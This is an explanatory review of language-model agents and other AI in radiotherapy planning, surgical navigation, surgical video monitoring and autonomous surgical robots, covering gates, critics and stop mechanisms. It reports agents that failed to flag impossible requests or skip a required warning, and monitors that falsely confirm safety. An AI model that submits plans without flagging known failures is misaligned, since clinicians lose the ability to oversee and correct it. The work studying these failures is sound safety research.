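In *Local large language model-guided optimization for prostate radiotherapy planning*, Nusrat, Luo and colleagues (2026) had the model report which goals it had met and how confident it was, but used only the software's pass or fail results for the safety check. The software also rejected malformed replies, priorities outside the range 1 to 200 and changes to goals that did not exist. The researchers did not log how often this happened, so the number of errors stopped is unknown.

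An earlier version of SAGE planned radiosurgery, in which a brain tumour receives a large dose of radiation in a single session. In *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent*, Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues (2025) counted 457 instances in which a reasoning model appeared to verify a limit before acting. They found these instances mainly by searching for phrases such as "would exceed". Such a phrase shows only that the text mentions a check, so the dose calculation is still needed to determine whether the plan meets the limit.

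Other groups have tested similar agents. In *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration using a multimodal TPS-integrated compound AI* (2026), Maniscalco, Park and colleagues used seven agents to plan treatment for brain, lung and prostate cancer. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes a cervical cancer study by Wei and colleagues. All the results below come from past patients' scans or public datasets, and none measure patient outcomes.

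| Study | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, Nusrat and colleagues | 17 | No significant difference from human plans in target coverage; human plans spared the bladder and rectum better on some measures |
| Brain radiosurgery, Nusrat and colleagues | 41 | No significant difference on the four main measures; lower dose to the right inner ear |
| Brain, lung and prostate, Maniscalco and colleagues | 60 | Met 89.8% of dose criteria, compared with 85.2% for human plans |
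| Cervical cancer, Wei and colleagues | 35 | Dose fitted the target more closely and evenly than in human plans |
| Head and neck, Miao and colleagues | 60 | Share of plans meeting every criterion rose from 13.0% to 20.5% |

These results show that the agents can produce competitive plans, but the design of several comparisons favours them. The radiosurgery study did not test formally for equivalence, so the agent's plans could still be modestly worse despite the finding of "no significant difference". The prostate study counted a missed goal as acceptable if the physician-approved plan for the same patient had missed it too.

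The 89.8% figure uses the best of five attempts for each patient, while the human planners' figure comes from one finished plan per patient. By the fifth attempt, the average was 86.0%, close to the human score. A hospital could still reasonably keep the best attempt, since software can calculate the score. The advantage also depended on the technique. With fixed beams, 25 of 30 plans improved and none got worse, but with beams that rotate around the patient, 10 improved and 12 got worse.

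In Miao and colleagues' study, almost 80% of the final plans still missed at least one criterion, as did 85.0% of the expert reference plans. Software that blocked every plan with a missed criterion would therefore block most of the experts' plans too. Someone has to decide which limits are absolute and which a clinician may relax to improve tumour coverage.

### Do critic agents improve the plans?

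Some systems add a language model to check the planner's work. In *Automated radiotherapy treatment planning guided by GPT-4Vision* (2024), GPT-4V reviewed the plans, gave feedback and approved the final version. Maniscalco and colleagues' critic model could reject dangerous instructions, such as one that set a minimum radiation dose for a healthy organ. Both the critic and the planner ran on GPT-5.2, so they could easily miss the same errors.

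Miao and colleagues compared planning with and without a critic, using GPT-5.6 Sol as both planner and critic. They measured how far plans exceeded or fell short of each clinical criterion, then averaged the results. This average fell by 0.610 gray with the planner alone and by 0.613 gray with the critic added, a negligible difference. There may have been little left for the critic to improve, because it saw only the proposals that the planner had chosen for a full calculation, and the planner was already using the calculated dose to correct its plans. A critic might help more with plans that software can't simulate.

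### Requests that no plan can meet

A planning agent also has to recognise when to stop. *OpenGray* (Nusrat and Thind, 2026) tested this with head and neck cases that included impossible requests. In the hardest kind, the target overlapped the jaw, and the request called for a high dose in nearly all of the target and a low dose in nearly all of the jaw. The tissue where they overlap can't receive both.

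Whether the request is possible depends on counting voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan. Suppose the target and jaw share 100 voxels. The goals allow 30 voxels of the target to receive too little radiation and 40 voxels of the jaw to receive too much. Each shared voxel must use up one of these allowances, and there are only 70, so no plan can succeed. In general, a request is impossible if:

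shared voxels > permitted underdosed target voxels + permitted overdosed jaw voxels

Nusrat and Thind tested two arrangements with Terra, a version of GPT-5.6. In one, the model reviewed the request and either referred it for human review or passed it to a rule-based planning script. In the other, the model did all the planning itself. They ran each arrangement twice on ten overlap cases. The reviewing model referred the case for human review in 50% of runs, and the planning model did so in 25%. Simple arithmetic checks on the same case summaries flagged nine of the ten cases.

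The planning agent's results also show that checking whether repeated answers agree can miss errors. The agent asked for review in only five of its 20 attempts, so in at least five of the ten cases, both attempts wrongly ended with a submitted plan. Software comparing the two attempts would have found no disagreement in those cases.

The arithmetic checks had an advantage because Nusrat and Thind wrote them for these particular conflicts. They would not catch unanticipated kinds of conflict. The language models did detect problems stated openly in the request. Both arrangements flagged for review every request that named an organ missing from the case.

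The weakness on overlap cases is hard to see in the overall scores because those cases made up only 9% of the score. Overall, the reviewing model made the right decision 95.4% of the time and the planning agent 92.1%.

When the planning agent missed a conflict, it did list the goals its plan had failed to meet, so a clinician would have had a warning but not the reason for it. The same systems also missed required goals in 24% of their plans for difficult but feasible requests, so a clinician can't tell from a list of missed goals whether to change the request or ask for a better plan.

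### An agent with no way to stop

Nusrat and Thind also examined the logs of 39 SAGE radiosurgery runs from July to September 2026. The agent met every goal in 35 of them. In each of the other four, it used all ten of its attempts, and one goal failed every time. The agent correctly named the failing goals in all 88 of its replies, but its instructions included no option to stop or ask for help.

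For one patient, the instructions told the agent to write "not feasible with priorities" if a dose limit still failed after four attempts, but it never did. The software showed the model only the three most recent attempts and not the attempt number, so at the seventh attempt the model counted only three and postponed the warning.

In another run, the model shortened its list of seven changes, and only the first reached the planning software. The last two attempts produced no new dose calculation, and the log repeated the old values. A simple check that each attempt had produced a new calculation would have caught this fault, which was not visible from the final results alone.

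Nusrat and Thind recommend giving planning agents an explicit action for stopping and requesting review, a rule for when to use it, and the information needed to apply that rule. Ordinary software could count the agent's attempts and stop the loop, so that stopping would not depend on the language model.

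## Can navigation and video monitoring reveal that a plan is wrong?

Surgical navigation can reveal that an instrument is in the wrong place or heading the wrong way, but not that the patient needed a different operation. Software that analyses surgical video could in principle catch other mistakes, such as clipping before the anatomy is clear. However, the general-purpose models researchers have tested recognise too little of what happens in an operation to do this reliably. The navigation evidence comes from systems that are not language models, while most of the video tests used vision-language models.

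### From scan to screen

Suppose a language model has proposed a route to a brain tumour and the surgeon has approved it. Navigation then helps the surgeon follow the route:

1. Imaging. The patient has a CT or MRI scan, usually before the operation.
2. Segmentation. Software or a clinician outlines the tumour, blood vessels and other structures on the scan.
3. Registration. The surgeon touches markers on the patient's head with a pointer. Software then shifts and rotates the scan until its markers line up with the real ones as closely as possible.
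4. Tracking. Cameras or magnetic sensors follow the instruments and a reference frame on the patient.
5. Display. A screen shows the tip of the instrument on the scan, often with the outlines and the planned route.
6. Re-checking. The surgeon touches a landmark they can recognise by sight, such as the bridge of the nose, and sees whether the display shows the pointer in the same place.

Re-checking matters because an error in an early step carries through to every later step, as Cho, Zou and colleagues point out in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (2026). If the registration is off by 4 mm, a precise robot or a surgeon with a steady hand will still follow the wrong route.

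### Why a good match at the markers isn't enough

In 1998, Fitzpatrick and colleagues published an approximation for the error at the target:

TRE² ≈ (FLE² ÷ N) × (1 + S ÷ 3)

S = d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²

- TRE is the target registration error, the distance between where navigation places the target and where the target is.
- FLE is the marker error, the typical distance between a marker's measured position and its true one.
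- N is the number of markers.
- d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the target's distances from three perpendicular axes that run through the centre of the group of markers.
- f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the markers' own typical distances from those axes.

S, the summed distance ratio, is large when the target is far from the centre of the markers relative to the markers' spread. With a marker error of 1 mm, six markers and an S of 6, TRE² is (1 ÷ 6) × (1 + 6 ÷ 3), or 0.5 mm², so the expected error is about 0.7 mm. This is a root-mean-square average over many registrations, so the error will be larger in some patients.

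If the surgeon places all six markers on the forehead and the tumour is at the back of the head, S might be 30 instead of 6. The expected error at the tumour is then about 1.4 mm, even though the surgeon located the markers just as well. With the original placement, doubling the number of markers to 12 would reduce the expected error from 0.7 mm to 0.5 mm, and so would spreading the six markers twice as far apart.

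Navigation software often reports how closely the markers line up after registration, but this figure doesn't depend on where the target is. With six markers and a marker error of 1 mm, the expected mismatch is about 0.8 mm whether the tumour is beside the markers or far from them. Using fewer markers can make the match look better while reducing accuracy at the target. With three markers, the expected mismatch falls to about 0.6 mm because three points are easier to line up than six, but the expected error at a target in the same position relative to the markers' spread rises to 1 mm.

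The formula also assumes that the marker errors are random and that the body keeps its shape. If the scalp slides 3 mm after the scan and carries every marker with it, the markers can still line up perfectly while navigation places the tumour 3 mm from its true position. The surgeon could detect this error by touching a bony landmark, but not by touching the markers again.

### Can anyone spot a bad registration?

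Software and people both have trouble recognising a bad registration. Cho and colleagues report that even sophisticated image-based systems commonly have registration errors above clinically acceptable limits, and that robots typically carry out their plans without an independent check of the registration. An experienced surgeon working by hand may notice and compensate for a slight misalignment, but a robot will put the instrument or implant in the wrong place unless the system or the operator detects the error.

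In 2015, Varnavas and colleagues developed an automatic check of registration, the matching of X-ray images to a three-dimensional scan. It failed in more than 6% of cases even in the application they had designed it for. Cho's group later tested whether people could judge registration by eye in robotic spine surgery. Users could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to verify a registration reliably. A study of the pelvis had similar results. X-rays are hard to judge by eye because they flatten depth, so a bone's image barely changes when the bone moves directly towards or away from the detector.

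People do better when both images are three-dimensional. Augmented-reality displays, which lay virtual anatomy over the real scene, have helped surgeons align the two more precisely and locate landmarks on the skull. Geshvadi and colleagues instead mapped how confidence in the registration varied across the surgical field during a simulated tumour removal. Such a map is more useful than a single overall figure because a registration can be accurate near the forehead and poor near the tumour. The map still depends on an estimate of the error, so any error the estimate leaves out, such as error from the scalp sliding, could occur in an area the map shows as reliable.

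### Measurements that should change the plan

A registration that was accurate at the first incision can become inaccurate during surgery. When a surgeon opens the skull, fluid drains away and the brain can sink by a centimetre or more. The scan on the display still shows the brain in its old position. The bones have not moved, so re-checking the bridge of the nose will not reveal the problem. The surgeon needs to check a landmark on the brain itself, such as a recognisable blood vessel, or take a new image.

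New measurements can show that a plan no longer suits the patient, but most of them have more than one explanation.

| New measurement | What it may mean | Possible change of plan | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landmark no longer matches the display | Tissue or the reference frame has moved | Register again, or stop relying on the display | The surgeon touched the wrong point |
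| A repeat scan shows tumour left behind | Tissue has shifted, or the original outline was wrong | Remove more, or stop if the remainder is too close to a vital area | Blood or swelling that looks like tumour |
| A nerve signal weakens | The nerve is under pressure or losing its blood supply | Pause and reverse the last step | Anaesthetic drugs, low blood pressure or a loose electrode |
| Bleeding increases | The surgeon has damaged a vessel | Control the bleeding, then reconsider the approach | Rinsing fluid that makes a small bleed look larger |

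In nerve monitoring, the team stimulates a nerve and records the response further along its path. In spine surgery, a common warning level for sensory signals is a 50% fall in their size. When a signal falls that far, the team checks the patient's blood pressure, the anaesthetic and the electrodes, and the surgeon reviews what they did just before the fall. If they had just straightened the spine with metal rods, they may loosen the rods and wait for the signal to recover. The planned correction might have been right for the scan but more than this patient's spinal cord could tolerate.

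This closed loop includes people, and it works best if the team agrees beforehand which measurements would make them stop. Otherwise, a surgeon close to finishing may be tempted to explain away a warning.

A language model can't use a new measurement unless someone enters it or the system receives it automatically. If the surgeon asks for a revised plan after the brain has shifted, a model that has only the original scan may propose the old route again.

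### What navigation cannot detect

Navigation compares the position of an instrument with the plan, so it can show that the instrument has departed from the plan, but not that the plan's purpose is wrong. It would guide a surgeon just as accurately along a route that neurosurgeons in Tseng and Wang's study considered inappropriate.

A plan can be wrong in ways that the display would not show, even if the instrument followed the route to within a millimetre. The patient may not need the operation at all, for example if the apparent tumour on the scan is an abscess, a collection of pus that needs different treatment. The plan could also be for the wrong operation, such as removing the whole tumour when taking a small sample would be safer. Or it could ignore what the patient wants. For example, it might call for removing all of an interpreter's tumour when she would rather live with some of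 it than risk losing her speech.

Other checks can catch some of these mistakes. A pathologist who examines a tissue sample during the operation may find infection instead of cancer. No instrument can measure a patient's preferences, though, and a patient under general anaesthetic can't be asked. The surgeon has to compare the plan with the patient's wishes before the operation.

### When the plan and the display share a mistake

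A display can't reveal an error in the plan if both rely on the same faulty information. Suppose the planner chooses a route that passes 3 mm from the software's outline of an artery, but the artery wall is really 4 mm closer to the route than the outline shows. The route then runs 1 mm inside the artery wall, but the display uses the same outline and shows the surgeon 3 mm of clearance. The more closely the surgeon follows the route, the more certain the injury becomes.

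A faulty registration can have the same effect by moving the plan and everything on the display together. Asking a language model to check the route wouldn't help if the model received the same outline. Agreement between sources is reassuring only if they could have disagreed, and the same applies to two models that read the same incomplete chart.

To catch the error, the surgeon needs information from outside this chain. The original scan could reveal a bad outline, but not a bad registration. An ultrasound probe that detects blood flow could reveal either error, because it finds the artery in the patient's body rather than on the scan. The camera view can also help, unless bone or other tissue hides the artery.

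### The TruDi reports

The February 2026 Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. It reports that the medical device company Acclarent announced in 2021 that it was adding machine learning to the system. The software, which is not a language model, identifies and outlines parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

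In the roughly three years before the AI was added, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these cases allegedly involved the system showing surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after injury to a major artery.

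Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One lawsuit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' allegations. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* also lists one of the strokes, but it cites Reuters' reporting, so it doesn't independently confirm the account.

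Acclarent has denied the allegations in court filings and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and the navigation system in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. Integra said the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

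Incident reports can't settle this dispute. They often lack detail, and the FDA sometimes receives several for one event. If surgeons used TruDi in many more operations after 2021, reports could have risen without any increase in the risk to each patient. Greater awareness of the AI could also have prompted more people to file reports.

The reported errors in an instrument's displayed position could have a cause unrelated to the AI. That position normally depends on registration and tracking, whereas the AI features that Reuters describes outline anatomy and calculate paths. Those features could produce the shared failure described above, but Reuters does not report evidence that they did.

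To find the cause of an injury, investigators would need the original scan, the registration results and a log of the instrument positions shown on the display. They could then compare where navigation showed the instrument with where the injury occurred. To tell whether the AI features made TruDi less safe overall, they would also need injury rates per operation with and without those features.

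### What can models recognise in surgical video?

Video monitoring could be a more independent check than the navigation display, because a camera shows the tissue as it is now. But to detect that a plan is going wrong, software has to recognise the instruments, what they are doing and the stage of the operation.

Zhang, Han and colleagues tested these abilities in *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026). Their benchmark, SurgKnowBench, has 376,602 samples from 11 public datasets covering seven procedures, including gallbladder removal, gastric bypass and cataract surgery. They gave the tasks to 17 vision-language models with no additional surgical training.

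| Task | Best model's score | Score for always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the instruments in view | 26.1% | 13.5% |
| Name the instrument, its action and the tissue together | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Locate each instrument and name it | 22.7% | 0% |
| Identify the phase of the operation | 24.8% | 29.9% |
| Identify the current action | 27.1% | 17.6% |
| Judge whether the anatomy is clear enough to clip | 0.08 | 0 |
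| Rate the surgeon's skill | 0.14 | 0 |

The phase score is the share of correct answers. The other percentages are F1 scores, which fall when a model misses items or names ones that aren't there. The last two rows measure agreement with human raters, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

A monitor that can't identify the phase of an operation can't reliably detect whether the surgeon has skipped a step in the plan. The score of less than 5% for naming the instrument, action and tissue together is an even greater obstacle, because a monitor that doesn't recognise the tissue can't distinguish a planned cut through the cystic duct from an accidental one through the main bile duct.

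### A safety check that approves too much

The task closest to oversight is checking for the critical view of safety, which surgeons should obtain before they clip anything in a gallbladder removal. They must clear fat and scar tissue from around the cystic duct and artery, separate the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. If a plan calls for clipping before then, a good monitor would alert the surgeon to wait.

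Some models appeared accurate because they always gave the most common score. InternVL2.5-8B was right 71.2% of the time by doing this, but its agreement with the human raters was no better than chance. A monitor like this gives the surgeon no information, because it gives the same score whatever the video shows.

Other models often marked criteria as met when the raters had given low scores. GPT-4o-mini was right 15.6% of the time and Lingshu-32B, a medical model, 9.4%, both worse than the 32.8% expected from random answers. *How to Train a Surgeon?* (Maier, 2026) points out that wrongly marking a criterion as met is the more dangerous error. A false assurance could encourage a surgeon to clip too early, and surgeons may not question it. *The surgeon in the loop* (STITCHES, 2026) reports that surgeons in the gallbladder study accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays.

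Zhang and colleagues also tested whether 16 models would do better with a tool that outlines regions of an image and a searchable library of textbooks, guidelines, tutorial videos and case records. They used 952 samples that had proved difficult for models in the first stage. Fifteen of the 16 models got better at recognising instruments, and all 14 open-source models got better at recognising actions. But the best score for actions was 27.6%, below the 30.0% that a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

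The tools did not consistently improve judgements about the critical view. In a fairer comparison that changed only whether the tools were available, three of five models agreed more with the human raters and two agreed less. Guideline text can explain what the critical view should look like, but the model still has to recognise it in the patient, and the text sometimes led a model to abandon a correct reading of the image.

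These results may underestimate the best current systems. Maier notes that the researchers didn't test the strongest current models as agents, and that the critical view results rest on only 96 cases. All the tests used stored frames or short clips. A model with access to the full video might do better because it could follow a duct from one view to the next. It would also have to process the video as fast as the surgeon operates.

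In an earlier benchmark, *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Surgical Data* (2025), models could count and locate objects in surgical images about as well as in everyday ones, but did much worse on tasks that required medical knowledge. This suggests that medical knowledge is their main weakness. Models did poorly at locating instruments in SurgKnowBench, but that task also required them to name each instrument correctly. Specialised medical models performed worse than general-purpose models in the 2025 study and showed no consistent advantage in SurgKnowBench.

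### Video after the operation and live alerts

Software can already produce useful records of some operations from video. In a *Journal of the American College of Surgeons* study of 158 robotic prostate removals, experts found discrepancies in 29.1% of the AI's reports and 53.2% of the surgeons' own (OR Manager, *AI boosts accuracy in surgical reports, outperforming surgeons*, 2025). The software recognised the steps of the operation and matched them to prewritten text, which is easier than judging whether each step was right for the patient.

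A report of this kind could show that a surgeon departed from the plan, but it arrives too late to protect that patient. It also can't show whether the departure was a mistake, since a surgeon who skips a planned step because of unexpected scarring may have made the right decision.

Live monitoring is harder because the software has to warn in time. In 2024, *Vision-language models for automated video analysis and documentation in laparoscopic surgery* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 30 videos of gallbladder and appendix removals, using one frame per second. At that rate, a quick cut can happen between two frames. Analysing more frames would help but would also take more computing power and create more chances for false alarms.

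In October 2026, Abu Dhabi linked 60 operating rooms to Johnson & Johnson's Polyphonic platform, which looks for patterns associated with bleeding and other complications and alerts surgeons in real time (Khaleej Times, *'We want to redefine surgery'*, 2026). A clinical trial will run alongside the programme, so evidence about its benefits will come only after surgeons have begun to use it.

Such a trial should count false alarms as well as detected complications. If software checks for bleeding once a second during a one-hour operation, it makes 3,600 checks. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check would produce an average of three or four false alarms per operation, and surgeons might start to ignore them. The software could reduce false alarms by waiting until it detects bleeding in several frames in a row, but this would also delay real warnings.

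## How do robots guided by language models stop or correct an unsafe step?

A robot that detects a problem can correct its movement and continue, make a new plan, or stop and hand control to a person. Researchers have built all three responses into robots guided by language models, but have tested them mainly in simulations, on laboratory platforms and on animal tissue.

The table shows when each response would be the safer choice for a robot about to clip the cystic duct during a gallbladder removal.

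| Response | Example | Safer when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and continue | The clip applier is 2 mm to one side of the duct, so the robot moves it across | The plan is right, the error is small and the robot hasn't yet closed the clip | Repeated attempts injure the tissue |
| Make a new plan | The gallbladder has slipped out of the grasper, so the robot has to grasp it again before clipping | The goal is still right but the remaining steps no longer suit the situation | The new plan repeats the misreading that spoiled the old one |
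| Stop and hand over | The software can't tell which tube is the duct | The cause is unclear, or the next mistake would be permanent | The surgeon needs time to take over, and the patient may not be able to wait |

### Correcting a movement

SRT-H (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the Johns Hopkins robot that clips and cuts pig gallbladders, corrects its movements through short instructions in words. A high-level model chooses an instruction, and a low-level model turns it into movement.

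Every 3 seconds, the high-level model processes the five latest camera frames and produces three outputs, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study:

- a task, such as "place second clip on left tube"
- a correction, such as "move right arm to the right"
- a flag that indicates whether a correction is necessary.

The low-level model follows the correction if the flag is on and the task if it is off. Either way, it generates about two seconds of movement. The high-level model picks each correction from 18 kinds of motion, so it is much more limited than a chatbot.

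To teach the robot to recover, the researchers put it in bad positions, such as with the gripper off target, and demonstrated how to get out of them. They collected about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders, according to the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025). *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset covering the same phase of the operation, also includes recoveries, so other groups can train robots this way. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Axel Krieger, one of the developers, said the team had to predict the robot's small mistakes and add them to the training data. The robot may therefore be unable to recover from a mistake that nobody predicted.

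SRT-H successfully completed a 17-step procedure on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. The robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. In one case, the clip applier moved toward both tubes at once, and the high-level model redirected it to a single tube.

Corrections matter because a long procedure gives a robot many chances to fail. If a robot completed each of 17 steps 97% of the time and could never recover from a failure, it would finish only 60% of procedures (0.97¹⁷). If it recovered from 90% of its failures, each step would succeed 99.7% of the time and it would finish 95% of procedures.

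The high-level model set the flag correctly 95% of the time but chose the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed because it got a new instruction every 3 seconds and because moving an empty gripper the wrong way often does little harm. The same wrong move could tear an artery if the gripper were holding one.

A correction also has to leave the robot in a position from which it can finish the task. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) examined this in non-medical tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Without help, one robot stayed stuck at the drawer until time ran out. When a person's correction moved it down for half a second, it finished the task by itself. The study measures the benefit of corrections as the number of failures they repair minus the number of successes they spoil. Surgical studies should count both, because an unnecessary correction can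 move an instrument out of a good position.

Eight successes in eight attempts are too few to establish that SRT-H is reliable, since the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends down to 63%. The robot also paused for people to load clips and change tools. Because the gallbladders were outside the animals' bodies, it didn't have to deal with active bleeding or with tissue that moves as the animal breathes. It still worked when the researchers used red dye to imitate blood, but this didn't test whether it could control a bleeding vessel. Work in living bodies has begun. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes an appendix removal by a robot that learned from demonstrations.

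### Making a new plan

SuFIA (Moghani, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2024), an early design, could make a new plan or return control to the surgeon. It used GPT-4 Turbo to turn a surgeon's request into a plan and then into code for a research version of the da Vinci robot. Its instructions encouraged the model to check whether an object was in its planned position. When the researchers moved a needle during a simulated lift, the model detected the change through this check and planned the lift again.

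The instructions also required the model to return control if it couldn't find an object or determine how to do a task. In one simulation, a surgeon asked it to find the place to stitch. The camera software didn't find it, so the model returned control.

In laboratory tests with a physical robot, SuFIA lifted a needle in all ten attempts but passed it from one arm to the other in only five of ten. Two of the failures came from planning and three from execution. The robot's cable-driven arms did not always go exactly where the software sent them. Replanning often corrected these errors, but the robot sometimes dropped the needle. Planning took an average of 25.5 seconds out of a 61.4-second attempt, which would be too slow if a vessel were bleeding.

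SuFIA's main weakness as a safeguard is that it relied on the language model to decide when to check its work and when to hand over control. Moghani and colleagues give an example of the model handing over control, but they don't report how often it did so when it should have. SAGE, the radiotherapy agent, relied on its model in a similar way and never gave the warning its instructions called for.

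A newer system, RoboAssist, replans only the steps that a change affects. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it on a humanoid robot that fetches supplies and hands them to a surgeon in simulated operations, but doesn't operate on anyone. Its software keeps one list of what the surgical team is doing and another of what the robot has to do, and links the two. For example, the robot can't deliver gauze until the team has finished disinfecting the skin. If the software predicts that the team is about to finish, it may have the robot fetch the gauze, but the robot can't hand it over until a camera or a person confirms that the team has finished.

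Suppose the robot has to deliver scissors, then gauze, then a syringe. While it is carrying the scissors, the surgeon asks for the syringe before the gauze. The software finds the first step the request affects, keeps the steps before it, and writes new steps for the rest, so the scissors still arrive as planned. Before continuing, the software checks facts that may have changed, such as what the robot is holding.

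Jia and colleagues compared RoboAssist, which replans only the affected steps, with a version that rewrites all the unfinished steps. RoboAssist took 1.20 seconds on average to replan, and the full-rewrite version took 3.62 seconds. RoboAssist completed 13 of 16 trials in which the delivery order changed, and the full-rewrite version completed 11. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that RoboAssist replans faster is stronger than the evidence that it completes more trials.

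Partial replanning is safe only if the software correctly identifies which steps the change affects. If a surgeon finds an unexpected second artery beside the cystic duct, the team may have misread the anatomy from the start, which would put more than the next clip in doubt. A full review of the plan would then be safer, even if it takes longer.

### Stopping at a gate

In MedVLA, the decision to stop doesn't depend only on the language model. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *MedVLA*, built the system for electrode implantation, a task from brain surgery, and tried it on a laboratory platform with no tissue. The robot had to pass a needle with a tip about 10 micrometres wide through a hole of 30 by 50 micrometres in a flexible electrode. A human hair is wider than the hole. The system works in a loop:

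1. Two cameras photograph the needle and the electrode. The software adds the user's instruction and the robot's state, including the stage it has reached.
2. A vision-language model writes out its reasoning, a judgement of the situation and the name of one function. It has seven to choose from: adjust exposure, adjust focus, reset the working range, restart the camera, align the needle, insert it, or make an emergency stop.
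3. A gate checks that the function is on the list and that the robot's current state allows it. The rules cover whether the needle lines up with the hole, whether the image is clear enough and whether the workspace is ready.
4. If the function passes, the robot carries it out and the cameras take new pictures. A needle movement is limited to one small step.
5. If the function fails, the robot stops, checks its hardware, sounds an alarm and hands control to the operator. It doesn't try to replan, because Xie and colleagues judged that nobody could fully guarantee the safety of a new plan.

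The robot succeeded in 95% of 100 trials when it could make up to six decisions, and in 73% when it could make three. Two general-purpose robot models that produce continuous movements, OpenVLA and π0, succeeded in 8 and 15 trials, respectively. The comparison favours MedVLA to some extent because Xie and colleagues designed its training data and functions for this task. They also didn't compare it with a conventional camera-guided controller, which might align the needle well without a language model. They don't describe what happened in the five failures, which matters because running out of decisions with the needle in mid-air would be much less serious than driving it into the electrode.

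A separate test on 1,000 stored examples shows where the model made mistakes. It chose the right function in 950. It was right in all 100 examples that called for an emergency stop, and all 50 errors fell in three other categories:

| Right function | Examples | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Align the needle | 113 | 31 |
| Insert the needle | 60 | 11 |
| Adjust focus | 243 | 8 |

Training the model to write out its reasoning raised its overall accuracy from 85.3% to 95.0%, but the model missed more of the insertions, mostly because it chose to align the needle again. That mistake adds about ten seconds. Inserting the needle when it still needs aligning would be more dangerous, but the published results don't show how many of the 31 alignment errors were of this kind.

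### What a gate misses

A gate can let through an action that is allowed but wrong. In more than 500 further tests of MedVLA, the gate rejected the model's choice only twice, both times because the function wasn't on the list. The rules about the robot's state never rejected anything. If the model was wrong as often as in the stored examples, about 25 of 500 choices were mistaken and the gate let almost all of them through. Many of these would have been harmless, such as an extra alignment. Xie and colleagues didn't run the robot without the gate for fear of damaging the equipment, so they couldn't measure how many failures the gate prevents.

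A similar gate for gallbladder surgery might allow the robot to clip if a clip is loaded, the picture is sharp and a tube is between the jaws. If that tube is the main bile duct, all three conditions are met and the robot clips the wrong structure. Xiang (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, notes that most bile duct injuries follow misidentified anatomy rather than a technical slip. A gate that checks only these conditions would therefore miss the more common cause of injury.

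Engineers could add a clinical condition to the gate. Xiang describes software that checks for the critical view of safety at the moment of clipping, and either confirms it or asks the surgeon to verify it. Developers can use past cases to keep the average rate of false confirmations below a chosen limit, but as with conformal prediction, the rate could be higher for patients with unusual anatomy. Xiang also cites video reviews showing that surgeons often believe they have the critical view when they don't, so asking them to verify it won't catch every error.

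MedVLA's gate has no rules about anatomy or about how tissue responds to an instrument, and Xie and colleagues name these as the next rules to add.

### How far does an instrument travel before it stops?

An instrument keeps moving while the software detects a problem and the surgeon reacts. If it moves at 5 mm per second, the alarm takes 0.3 seconds and the surgeon needs 1 second to react, it travels:

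distance = speed × (alarm delay + reaction time) = 5 × (0.3 + 1) = 6.5 mm

The instrument moves 1.5 mm before the alarm sounds and another 5 mm before the surgeon stops it. If it started 3 mm from an artery and moved towards it, it would reach the artery 0.3 seconds after the alarm.

The same formula gives a speed limit. Part of the clearance has to allow for uncertainty about where the instrument is, including registration error:

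highest safe speed = (clearance − position error) ÷ total delay

With 3 mm of clearance and 1 mm of position error, the instrument has 2 mm to spare. If waiting for the surgeon to stop it takes 1.3 seconds, it could move at no more than 1.5 mm per second. If the software stopped it without waiting for the surgeon, the delay would be 0.3 seconds and the limit would rise to 6.7 mm per second.

An instrument moving at 5 mm per second and slowing by 50 mm per second every second travels another 0.25 mm while braking (speed² ÷ twice the deceleration). With an automatic stop, it would travel 1.75 mm in total, leaving only 0.25 mm of the 2 mm. Designers need a larger margin if the alarm is sometimes late.

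The next table applies the formula to the example and to two response times that Jia and colleagues measured on their humanoid robot. It ignores braking.

| What triggers the stop | Delay | Distance at 5 mm per second | Speed limit with 2 mm to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force sensor, RoboAssist | 0.02 s | 0.1 mm | 100 mm per second |
| Automatic stop, example | 0.3 s | 1.5 mm | 6.7 mm per second |
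| Surgeon after an alarm, example | 1.3 s | 6.5 mm | 1.5 mm per second |
| Vision-language model, RoboAssist | 4.8 s | 24 mm | 0.4 mm per second |

A vision-language model that takes almost five seconds to respond is too slow to stop a moving instrument in an emergency, but it could still help with slower decisions, such as whether to start the next step. The force sensor is much faster, but it responds only after the robot has touched something, and a sharp blade can cut tissue with very little force, so the two work best together. In trials where the hazard was outside the cameras' view, RoboAssist made a protective response 40% of the time without its fast sensor checks and 100% of the time with them, though Jia and colleagues ran only five such trials.

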